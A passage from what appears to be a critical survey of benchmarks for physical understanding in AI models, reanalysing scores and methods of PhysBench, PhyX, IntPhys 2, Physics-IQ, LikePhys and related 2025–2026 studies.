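A score of 40% then corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers, and 49.5% to about 33%. The formula is rough because a model can also rule out some options.

A model can score below the 25% expected from guessing if it doesn't answer in the required form. Chat-UniVi-13B, an open-weight video model, scored 10.4%. PhysBench reports that many video models described the clip instead of choosing an option.

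PhysBench sorts models into three types. Image models accept one picture, so they received eight frames of each clip joined into a single image. Video models accept one clip. General models accept several images and clips mixed with text. Only general models answered the full set, because image and video models skipped every question that mixes several images or clips.

Image models and general models answered considerably different sets of questions. The published percentages are possible only with certain question counts, which imply that image models answered 89 questions on motion and general models answered 1,446. The difference of 1,357 almost exactly matches the 1,356 questions made from nuScenes, a set of driving videos. Each of these shows a street with an arrow drawn on it and asks which of four pictures a person following the arrow would probably see. They make up about two thirds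 of the relationships questions for general models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 38.1%, measured as an image model, therefore can't be ranked against GPT-4o's 49.5%, measured as a general model.

### The scores of 2024 models

Twelve paid graduate students who had passed a short test of basic physical knowledge answered the questions in ten online sessions without a time limit and averaged 95.9%. At 15 seconds per question, the whole set takes about 42 hours.

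Careful people agreed with 95.9% of PhysBench's reference answers, which would be very unlikely if many of those answers were wrong. Defects like the bridge question therefore probably account for a few points at most. Most text benchmarks in this report have no comparable check.

PhysBench reports results for 75 models, 39 of them in the main results. Most scored near 40%, and GPT-4o was the best of the 39 with 49.5%. The other 36 are in an appendix, where OpenAI's o1 reached 55.1%. The table gives percentages only for general models, so every model in it answered the same questions.

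| Solver | Properties | Relationships | Scene | Dynamics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 97.1 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| o1 | 59.3 | 73.8 | 41.0 | 49.2 | 55.1 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 58.8 | 67.5 | 39.0 | 45.0 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | 56.9 | 64.8 | 30.2 | 47.0 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.3 | 63.6 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 49.1 |
| LLaVA-interleave | 47.2 | 44.6 | 35.6 | 37.2 | 41.0 |
| VILA-1.5-8B | 33.4 | 29.9 | 30.9 | 35.9 | 32.9 |

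In the PhysBench paper's appendix, InternVL2.5-38B, an open-weight model from December 2024, beat GPT-4o. This undermines Chow and colleagues' conclusion that closed models were well ahead of open-weight ones, which they based on the main results, where GPT-4o beat the best open-weight general model, LLaVA-interleave, by 8.5 points.

The low scene scores come almost entirely from two subclasses, viewpoint and light. o1 answered 47.3% of the viewpoint questions and 30.3% of the light questions correctly, compared with 95.6% on temperature and 81.8% on air. Judging from the percentages, there are more than 1,000 questions each on viewpoint and light, but only 68 on temperature and 55 on air. No model in the appendix scored above 36.5% on light, apart from an entry for MolmoE-72B that repeats the model's figures from a different table.

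Models may have missed changes of light that people see easily. In one printed example, the options were a weaker light, a stronger light and two changes of colour. Two models chose the weaker light and GPT-4o chose the stronger one. All three were wrong, so the colour must have changed, but GPT-4o reported no noticeable shift in colour. The team had reduced every image for the GPT models to 512 by 512 pixels, which may hide fine detail but is unlikely to hide a change of colour across a whole scene.

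### Model size and other benchmarks

The team also claimed that larger models do no better on PhysBench, citing VILA-1.5, an open-weight family whose score fell from 34.1% with 3 billion parameters to 32.9% with 8 billion. But the version with 13 billion scored 37.2%. In the appendix, scores for the InternVL2.5 family rise steadily from 36.2% with 1 billion parameters to 51.9% with 38 billion, then level off at 51.2% with 78 billion. Size evidently helped in that family, though the larger versions also contain different language models.

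PhysBench correlates ten models' scores on its questions with their scores on other vision-language benchmarks. It concludes that the benchmark measures something different from the others and is most similar to POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. Ten models are too few to support these conclusions. With ten data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and the paper calculates dozens of correlations, so some could pass that threshold by chance.

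The POPE result probably comes from the two versions of InstructBLIP. They scored about 79% on POPE, while the other eight models scored between 84.4% and 86.3%. Both also did badly on PhysBench, with 23.8% and 29.9%. The ten models also include both image models and general models, and the two groups' PhysBench scores cover different questions.

### Perception errors and missing knowledge

Experts sorted the mistakes that three models made on 500 questions into six categories, using the models' explanations. Perception errors, in which a model misreads what is in the picture, were the largest group, making up 37% of mistakes for GPT-4o, 40% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 45% for Phi-3V. Missing knowledge came next, with 34%, 35% and 23%.

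The printed examples don't fit these figures. GPT-4o got 54 of the 60 questions wrong, and the team labelled 38 of the errors as perception, 14 as reasoning and only two as missing knowledge. If a third of all its errors came from missing knowledge, a random selection of 54 would contain about 18. The printed examples may not be a random selection, or the experts may have applied the labels inconsistently. The labels are also hard to apply, because a model that mistakes a guided beam of light for refraction may not know about total internal reflection, or may not have seen that the beam stays in the water.

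The explanations are also weak evidence, because the models usually gave their answer first and justified it afterwards. The same order weakens the team's test of step-by-step reasoning, which found that the usual prompt, "Let's think step by step", had almost no effect on scores. Their version of the prompt told the model to select an option and then explain its choice, so the reasoning came too late to change the answer.

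Scores were much lower when a written description replaced the picture. This suggests that most questions, unlike the one about fruit, depend on the image, or at least on details that the models' descriptions left out.

Chow and colleagues believe the models lack this knowledge because their training data consists mostly of captions and descriptions. They counted words and found that terms such as "direction" are much rarer in the training data of three open-weight models than in PhysBench. Questions about movement naturally use such words, so the counts are weak evidence of what a model can learn from the videos themselves.

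As a second piece of evidence, they paired 200 PhysBench questions with similar examples and showed the models these examples either in further training or in the prompt. Scores improved, but because the examples resembled the questions, the models may have learned the question types more than the physics.

In a more convincing test, the team trained Phi-3V on PhysBench data and then tested it on questions from three older benchmarks. ContPhy covers fluids, ropes, cloth and balls, Physion++ tests predictions of whether two objects will collide, and EmbSpatial tests spatial relations in indoor scenes. The last column gives the results for PhysAgent, a set of aids that needs no further training. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

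| Test | Phi-3V | After training on PhysBench data | With PhysAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContPhy, properties | 49.3 | 64.5 | 52.0 |
| ContPhy, dynamics | 43.3 | 62.8 | 44.8 |
| Physion++ | 68.8 | 82.2 | 78.4 |
| EmbSpatial | 55.9 | 67.0 | 62.3 |

The largest gains are on ContPhy, but PhysBench uses ContPhy's digital objects in 1,000 of its own clips, so Phi-3V may have become familiar with how those scenes look. The gains of 13 points on Physion++ and 11 on EmbSpatial are better evidence that the model learned something more general.

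### PhysAgent and the robot trials

PhysAgent is a program that gives a vision-language model extra help with each question. It works in three steps:

1. It identifies the type of question and adds written hints for that type. For a question about light, it explains how shadows move when the light source moves.
2. It runs up to three specialised vision models. GroundingDINO finds named objects, SAM traces their outlines and Depth Anything estimates how far away they are. It can also look up the properties of objects in a stored collection of facts.
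3. The vision-language model reasons through this information and checks its logic before it answers.

The PhysBench paper reports that PhysAgent improved GPT-4o's performance by 18.4% overall and by 49.5% on scene questions, but doesn't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points. Relative gains would take GPT-4o from 49.5% to about 58.6% overall and from 30.2% to about 45% on scene questions. Gains in points would take it to 67.9% and 79.7%. The relative reading is more likely, because the paper gives GPT-4o's lead over LLaVA-interleave as 20.7%, which is the relative difference between their scores of 49.5% and 41.0%. However, the paper also writes some gains in points as percentages. For Physion++, it reports a 19.50% gain from training, which is relative, and a 9.6% gain from PhysAgent, which is in points.

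Part of the gain may be specific to PhysBench. The team wrote the hints with its question types in mind. They had also kept only the simulated images in which GroundingDINO, one of PhysAgent's tools, found every object correctly, so that tool was certain to work on them. The smaller gains on ContPhy, of 1.5 to 2.75 points for Phi-3V, suggest that the method helps less on questions it wasn't designed for.

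The robot trials used a seven-jointed arm in the MuJoCo simulator. A system called MOKA prompted GPT-4o for where to grasp an object and how to move, then turned the answer into motion. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials of each of five kinds of task.

| Task | MOKA alone | With PhysAgent | With training on PhysBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object in the right place | 6 | 8 | 9 |
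| Use the right force | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Pick the block of a given colour | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Pick the block in a given position | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Choose the right tool | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Total of 50 | 26 | 33 | 38 |

The paper describes steady gains from PhysAgent on all five tasks, but the position task did not improve. The overall rise from 26 to 33 successes is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The rise to 38 after training is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is more likely to be real.

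The force task is less physical than it sounds because the simulator treats every object as rigid, so an egg can't break. The team judged success by the force the model chose after receiving the object's approximate dimensions.

### PhyX: textbook problems with realistic pictures

PhysBench separates seeing from calculation. Many physics problems need both, because some of the data is in a diagram or photograph. *PHYX* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 such problems at university level, in mechanics, electromagnetism, thermodynamics, waves and acoustics, optics, and modern physics. Its images are meant to be realistic, unlike the simplified drawings common in earlier benchmarks.

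Each of the 3,000 problems comes in three versions. The first has the full textbook text, the second leaves out whatever the picture already shows, and the third keeps only the question and the picture. Every version comes both with four options and as an open question, which makes 18,000 test items. The team ran its experiments on 1,000 of the problems.

For open questions, fixed rules extract the final answer from the response, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 compares it with the reference several times. The answer counts as correct only if DeepSeek-V3 accepts it every time. In the team's check of 200 examples, DeepSeek-V3 judged more than 99% correctly.

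The human baseline comes from 15 physics students who each answered 18 open questions in the second version. The team divided them into three groups of five, which scored 75.6%, 77.8% and 78.9%, and labelled the groups the worst, medium and best experts. The best and worst groups differ by only three correct answers out of 90. Overall, 77.4% of the 270 answers were correct, with a standard error of at least 2.5 points.

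The best vision-language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 45.8% on the same version. Shen and colleagues took the gap of about 30 points as a sign that models lack physical reasoning. But with four options, o4-mini scored 86.9%. The table compares this with the score expected if a model solved the same share of questions as before and guessed on the rest. The two DeepSeek models and o3-mini can't process images, so they received captions written by GPT-4o.

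| Model | Open questions (%) | Expected with four options (%) | Actual with four options (%) | Open questions, question and picture only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.2 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 22.2 |
| o4-mini | 45.8 | 59.4 | 86.9 | 24.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.2 | 56.7 | 64.5 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.3 | 52.2 | 67.5 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 32.5 | 49.4 | 57.6 | 14.3 |
| o3-mini | 31.5 | 48.6 | 76.9 | 14.3 |

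DeepSeek-R1 did almost exactly as well as guessing would predict, but o4-mini and o3-mini beat the prediction by about 28 points. The options may have helped them spot a mistake or work backwards from the candidates. Alternatively, the extraction rules may have failed on the way these two models write their final answers, so that many of their correct open answers scored zero. The judge's 99% accuracy wouldn't reveal this, since the judge receives only what the rules extract. PHYBench had a similar problem with GPT-5.6-Sol.

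DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on the open questions without seeing the pictures. It solved half the problems using GPT-4o's captions, while GPT-4o itself solved only a third from the pictures. So the harder part for GPT-4o was often the reasoning after it had seen the picture. The paper's error analysis puts 39.6% of errors under visual reasoning, a category that combines seeing and reasoning.

Scores roughly halved when the text included only the question. The team interprets this as a sign that the models depend too much on text, but some of the deleted text may have contained data that the picture doesn't show, which would make those problems unsolvable. The students didn't try this version, so nobody knows how many of its problems can be solved.

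These PhyX scores are from 2025, and leading models have since become much better at physics problems with figures. GPT-6 Astra solved about 93% of the rebuilt PhD-exam problems that include a figure.

### Visual perception in 2026

The newer *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests visual perception on its own, without a focus on physics. It has 2,876 short-answer questions that ordinary people can reliably solve by looking, in seven categories that range from reading text to following moving objects. It excludes questions that a model could answer from text or general knowledge alone, as it could with PhysBench's question about the watermelon. People's ability to solve the tasks was established independently of model performance, and the models tested then showed consistent weaknesses.

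## IntPhys 2: telling possible events from impossible ones

In IntPhys 2, a model judges whether the events in a short video could happen, rather than choosing among four options as in PhysBench. The method comes from research on infants, who can't answer questions. Psychologists show a baby a possible event and an impossible one, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and time how long the baby looks at each. Babies look longer at the impossible event, which suggests that they didn't expect it. Psychologists call this method violation of expectation.

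Bordes and colleagues, most of them at Meta's research lab FAIR, released IntPhys 2 in June 2025. Its 1,416 videos last about ten seconds each and come from Unreal Engine, software for making video games. They test four principles:

- **Permanence.** An object still exists when nobody can see it.
- **Immutability.** An object keeps its shape and structure.
- **Spatio-temporal continuity.** An object moves smoothly and doesn't jump from place to place.
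- **Solidity.** Two objects can't pass through each other.

In every scene, something goes out of view for a while, either behind an obstacle or because the camera moves away, so a viewer has to remember what was there.

### Four videos for each scene

Suppose a ball lies on a table, and a screen rises in front of it and then drops. In the possible video the ball is still there, and in the impossible one it is gone. Two more videos begin with an empty table. After the screen drops, the table is still empty in the possible video, but a ball has appeared in the impossible one.

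A model that looked only at the final picture and called every video ending with a ball possible would get two of the four videos right, as would a model that applied the opposite rule. Looking only at the opening picture doesn't help either, because each opening leads to one possible and one impossible ending. To get more than half right, a model has to connect the beginning with the end.

Every scene in IntPhys 2 has four videos, two possible and two impossible. In one scene about solidity, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way. The ball either rolls straight on, which is possible only without the brick, or suddenly changes direction, which is possible only with it. A model that always answers "possible" therefore scores 50%, the same as one that guesses.

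### Asking for a verdict or measuring surprise

Vision-language models receive a video and a question about whether its events are possible. Bordes and colleagues tried three prompts, one of which required a digit instead of "yes" or "no", and ran each at least twice. The choice of prompt had a large effect on some models, and Qwen2.5-VL couldn't follow the digit prompt.

For models that predict video, the researchers measure surprise in four steps:

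1. They cut the video into overlapping windows, typically of 16 to 32 frames.
2. In each window, the model sees the first part and predicts the rest.
3. The difference between the prediction and the real frames is the model's surprise, which they average over the video.
4. They compare two videos with the same beginning, and the model succeeds if the impossible one has the higher surprise.

The comparison matters because some scenes are harder to predict than others, whether or not anything impossible happens. Scoring single videos is a harder test because one threshold has to work for every scene. Some models predict the missing pixels, while Meta's V-JEPA predicts a numerical summary of the missing part, so it doesn't have to get every visual detail right.

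### The 2025 scores

Bordes and colleagues also had people rate every video from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible). Three people rated each video, and the majority decided the result. Before starting, the raters watched ten videos of possible events to get used to the simulated scenes.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The main set has 1,012 videos and the held-out set has 344. The last column is for the original IntPhys, which has much simpler scenes.

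| Solver | Method | Main set | Held-out set | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Rating | 96.4 | 92.4 | – |
| V-JEPA 2 | Surprise | 57.5 | 56.4 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Verdict | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| V-JEPA | Surprise | 53.8 | 54.7 | 98.3 |
| GPT-4o | Verdict | 53.8 | 53.2 | – |
| VideoMAEv2 | Surprise | 53.8 | 53.5 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Verdict | 52.3 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
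| Qwen2.5-VL | Verdict | 52.3 | 49.1 | – |
| Cosmos-4B | Surprise | 49.4 | 48.8 | 85.4 |

The main-set scores overstate the models' ability because the team ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. If a model guessed on all 1,012 videos in 12 independent runs, its best run would score about 52.6%. The surprise scores apparently count the 506 pairs instead, so the best of 12 guessing runs would score about 53.6%. Most scores in the table are therefore hard to distinguish from guessing. The held-out scores come from a single run with the best settings from the main set. Gemini 2.5 Flash's held-out score of 56.1% is about 2.3 standard errors above chance, so it may reflect a slight ability to tell possible events from impossible ones.

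Scores on narrower groups of videos are even less reliable, because the team picked the best settings for each group separately. It also warns that the groups are small. V-JEPA 2 reached 75% on continuity with a moving camera, but only 46% on solidity with a fixed one.

### Learning physics by watching

Earlier in 2025, several members of the team had argued that a model trained only on ordinary video can develop an understanding of intuitive physics. Their main evidence was V-JEPA's score of 98.3% on the original IntPhys. V-JEPA had learned to fill in hidden parts of natural videos without being taught any rules about objects.

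IntPhys 2 limits that result but doesn't refute it. The new scenes have realistic lighting and backgrounds, and objects stay hidden for longer. Bordes and colleagues suspect that memory is a large part of the difficulty, because the model must see the crucial event and its consequence in the same window of frames. Spacing the frames further apart covers more time but makes the motion jerky. The models also did badly when the camera stood still, so camera movement doesn't explain the low scores.

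*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, a December 2025 opinion paper from New York University, tested whether models learn intuitive physics better from a child's view of the world than from internet video. A V-JEPA model trained on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months, scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%. A V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of instructional videos scored 54%, and a VideoMAE model trained on SAYCam scored 53%.

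With 506 pairs, each of these scores has a standard error of about two points, so the ranking isn't meaningful. A test on which every model is near chance also can't show which kind of video teaches the most physics. The experiment suggests that a few hundred hours of video from a child's viewpoint are too little for V-JEPA. It doesn't establish that vision alone is insufficient, and the team acknowledges that SAYCam is a small part of what a child sees. They propose adding records of the child's own movements, since children may learn physics partly by acting and watching what happens.

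### Answering "possible" to almost everything

A vision-language model can score about 50% by calling nearly every video possible. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Priors to Perception*, tested InternVL2.5-8B, an open-weight model, on IntPhys 2. It classified 93.5% of the possible videos correctly but only 6.9% of the impossible ones, for a total of 50.2%. The same bias would have produced a high score on a test with mostly possible videos.

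The team explains this as a conflict between what a model expects and what it sees. When GPT-4o was shown dominoes that fall although no ball touches them, it described how the ball had passed on its energy. The team then trained two models on 660 pairs of videos, with written explanations that start from what is visible. After this training, InternVL2.5-8B classified 45.5% of the possible and 56.7% of the impossible videos in IntPhys 2 correctly. Its bias had mostly gone, but its overall accuracy was only 51.1%.

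Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), another benchmark from Meta, penalizes this habit in its scoring. According to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, it pairs videos that differ only slightly but require opposite answers to the same question. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains that a model has to answer correctly for both videos. A model that ignores the video gives the same answer twice and always fails, while random guessing between two options succeeds on a quarter of the pairs. When Zhao and colleagues scored their own test videos this way, InternVL2.5-8B got 56% of the single videos right but only 13% of the pairs.

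### When surprise measures something else

A surprise score can also depend on the wrong thing. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, showed this with a simulated falling ball. The ball has either a solid platform or a gap below it, and it either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Only stopping on the platform and falling through the gap are physically possible.

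In 256 versions of this scene, V-JEPA 2's prediction error was larger on average when the ball stopped, with or without a platform. The larger error therefore corresponded to the impossible event above the gap but to the possible one above the platform. The four-video design exposes this kind of bias because a model with it gets one pair right and the other wrong. When the researchers used a single threshold for calling a video impossible, the classification was right 80.7% of the time above the gap and 27.1% above the platform, for an average of 53.9%.

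A second experiment replaced simulated clips of moving objects from Physion++ with one frozen frame each. A smaller V-JEPA 2 model usually made larger errors on the frozen frame than on the original clip, even though a still picture should be the easiest thing to predict. Changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the error, although the motion was the same.

V-JEPA 2 may hold information that its surprise doesn't reveal. To check, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal summaries of IntPhys 2 videos and tested it on scenes it hadn't seen. The classifier told possible from impossible events 57.9% of the time, against 49.2% for summaries from VideoMAEv2. The same method identified changes in colour and brightness 97.7% of the time, so V-JEPA 2's summaries reveal appearance far more clearly than physics. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports similar accuracy on GRASP, a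 related test with 2,048 pairs of possible and impossible videos, where a video model that had also trained on physical measurements over time picked the impossible one 57.8% of the time.

### A score of 93.3%

*GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that appears to come close to human performance. It uses four networks trained only on still images. Each network turns every frame into a list of numbers, and the method measures how smoothly the list changes from frame to frame, on the premise that an impossible event causes an abrupt change. On the pairs in IntPhys 2, the networks scored between 58.8% and 61.7% individually and 93.3% combined.

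According to the paper, the combination follows whichever network is most confident. However, 93.3% is what one would expect if a pair counted as solved whenever any of the four networks was right, since at least one of four random guesses would be right 93.75% of the time. The results on 18 pairs of videos from brain research fit this reading, since the combination got all 18 right although no single network got more than 11. Such a score isn't useful in practice, because choosing the right network would require knowing the answer.

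The scores for single networks are also doubtful. The paper reports an overall score of 61.7% for VOneNet, the best of the four, but that can't be the average of the scores in its appendix, which are 52.9% on the easy videos, 52.0% on the medium and 50.0% on the hard.

None of these 2026 studies tested that year's frontier models on IntPhys 2, so the low scores are weak evidence of what GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.1 Pro could do. The questions can still be used to test such models because Meta keeps the answers to the held-out set private.

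### Making a plausible video and judging one

Many newer tests examine video generators, which make videos from text or a starting image. Wu and colleagues treat inferring facts about the world from a video and producing a video as separate operations. A generator can choose the outcome, so it may do well by imitating the most common course of events. A model that judges videos must handle whatever they show, including rare events and violations of physics that last a fraction of a second. Generating can also be harder than judging, since most people would notice a ball that bounces wrongly but few could draw every frame of a correct bounce.

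In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) use Physics-IQ to test how well video generators continue real videos. The team filmed 66 events, such as falling dominoes, twice each from three angles. The generator receives either the first three seconds or only the last frame of that clip, and produces the next five seconds. A program compares where, when and how much the picture changes in the generated and real videos, on a scale where 100 is the agreement between two real takes. On a version called Physics-IQ Verified, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhiZero*, report 41.2 for their own generator, 39.5 for Cosmos3-Super and 26.5 for OpenAI's Sora 2. The score measures closeness to one particular recording, so a generator can lose points for a different outcome that is equally possible.

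*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the generator itself to tell possible videos from impossible ones. Most video generators learn by removing noise from videos. The team adds the same noise to a possible video and a matching impossible one, and checks which the generator restores more accurately, since a smaller restoration error means that it assigns the video a higher likelihood. The generator is wrong when it restores the impossible video more accurately, and guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Among 12 generators, error rates ran from 43.6% for Hunyuan T2V to 60.8% for AnimateDiff. They also varied widely between scenes. Hunyuan T2V was wrong on 25% of the pairs with a sliding block and 77% of those with waving cloth. Guessing can't explain an error rate so far above 50%, so something in the impossible cloth videos, perhaps simpler motion, must consistently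 make them easier for the generator to restore.

Generators may still encode more physics than either test measures. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three generators backwards, from a finished video to the noise that would have produced it. They recorded the generators' internal states and trained simple classifiers on them to predict whether the video was possible. On the original IntPhys and InfLevel, another test of possible and impossible events, the classifiers were right 81.3% of the time for the generator WAN-1.3B, against 71.4% for a version of V-JEPA 2. CogVideoX-2B, which had an error rate of 48.2% in LikePhys, also did better than V-JEPA 2 here. Classifiers trained on the compressed video that the generators take as input were right only 50% of the time, so the information must arise inside the generator.

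The classifiers were trained on labelled examples from the same tests, which makes the task easier than measuring a model's surprise without such training. They may have learned regularities of those particular videos along with the physics. Information that a classifier can extract from a model also doesn't have to affect the videos it generates, which would explain how a model could contain a signal about impossible events and still generate them.
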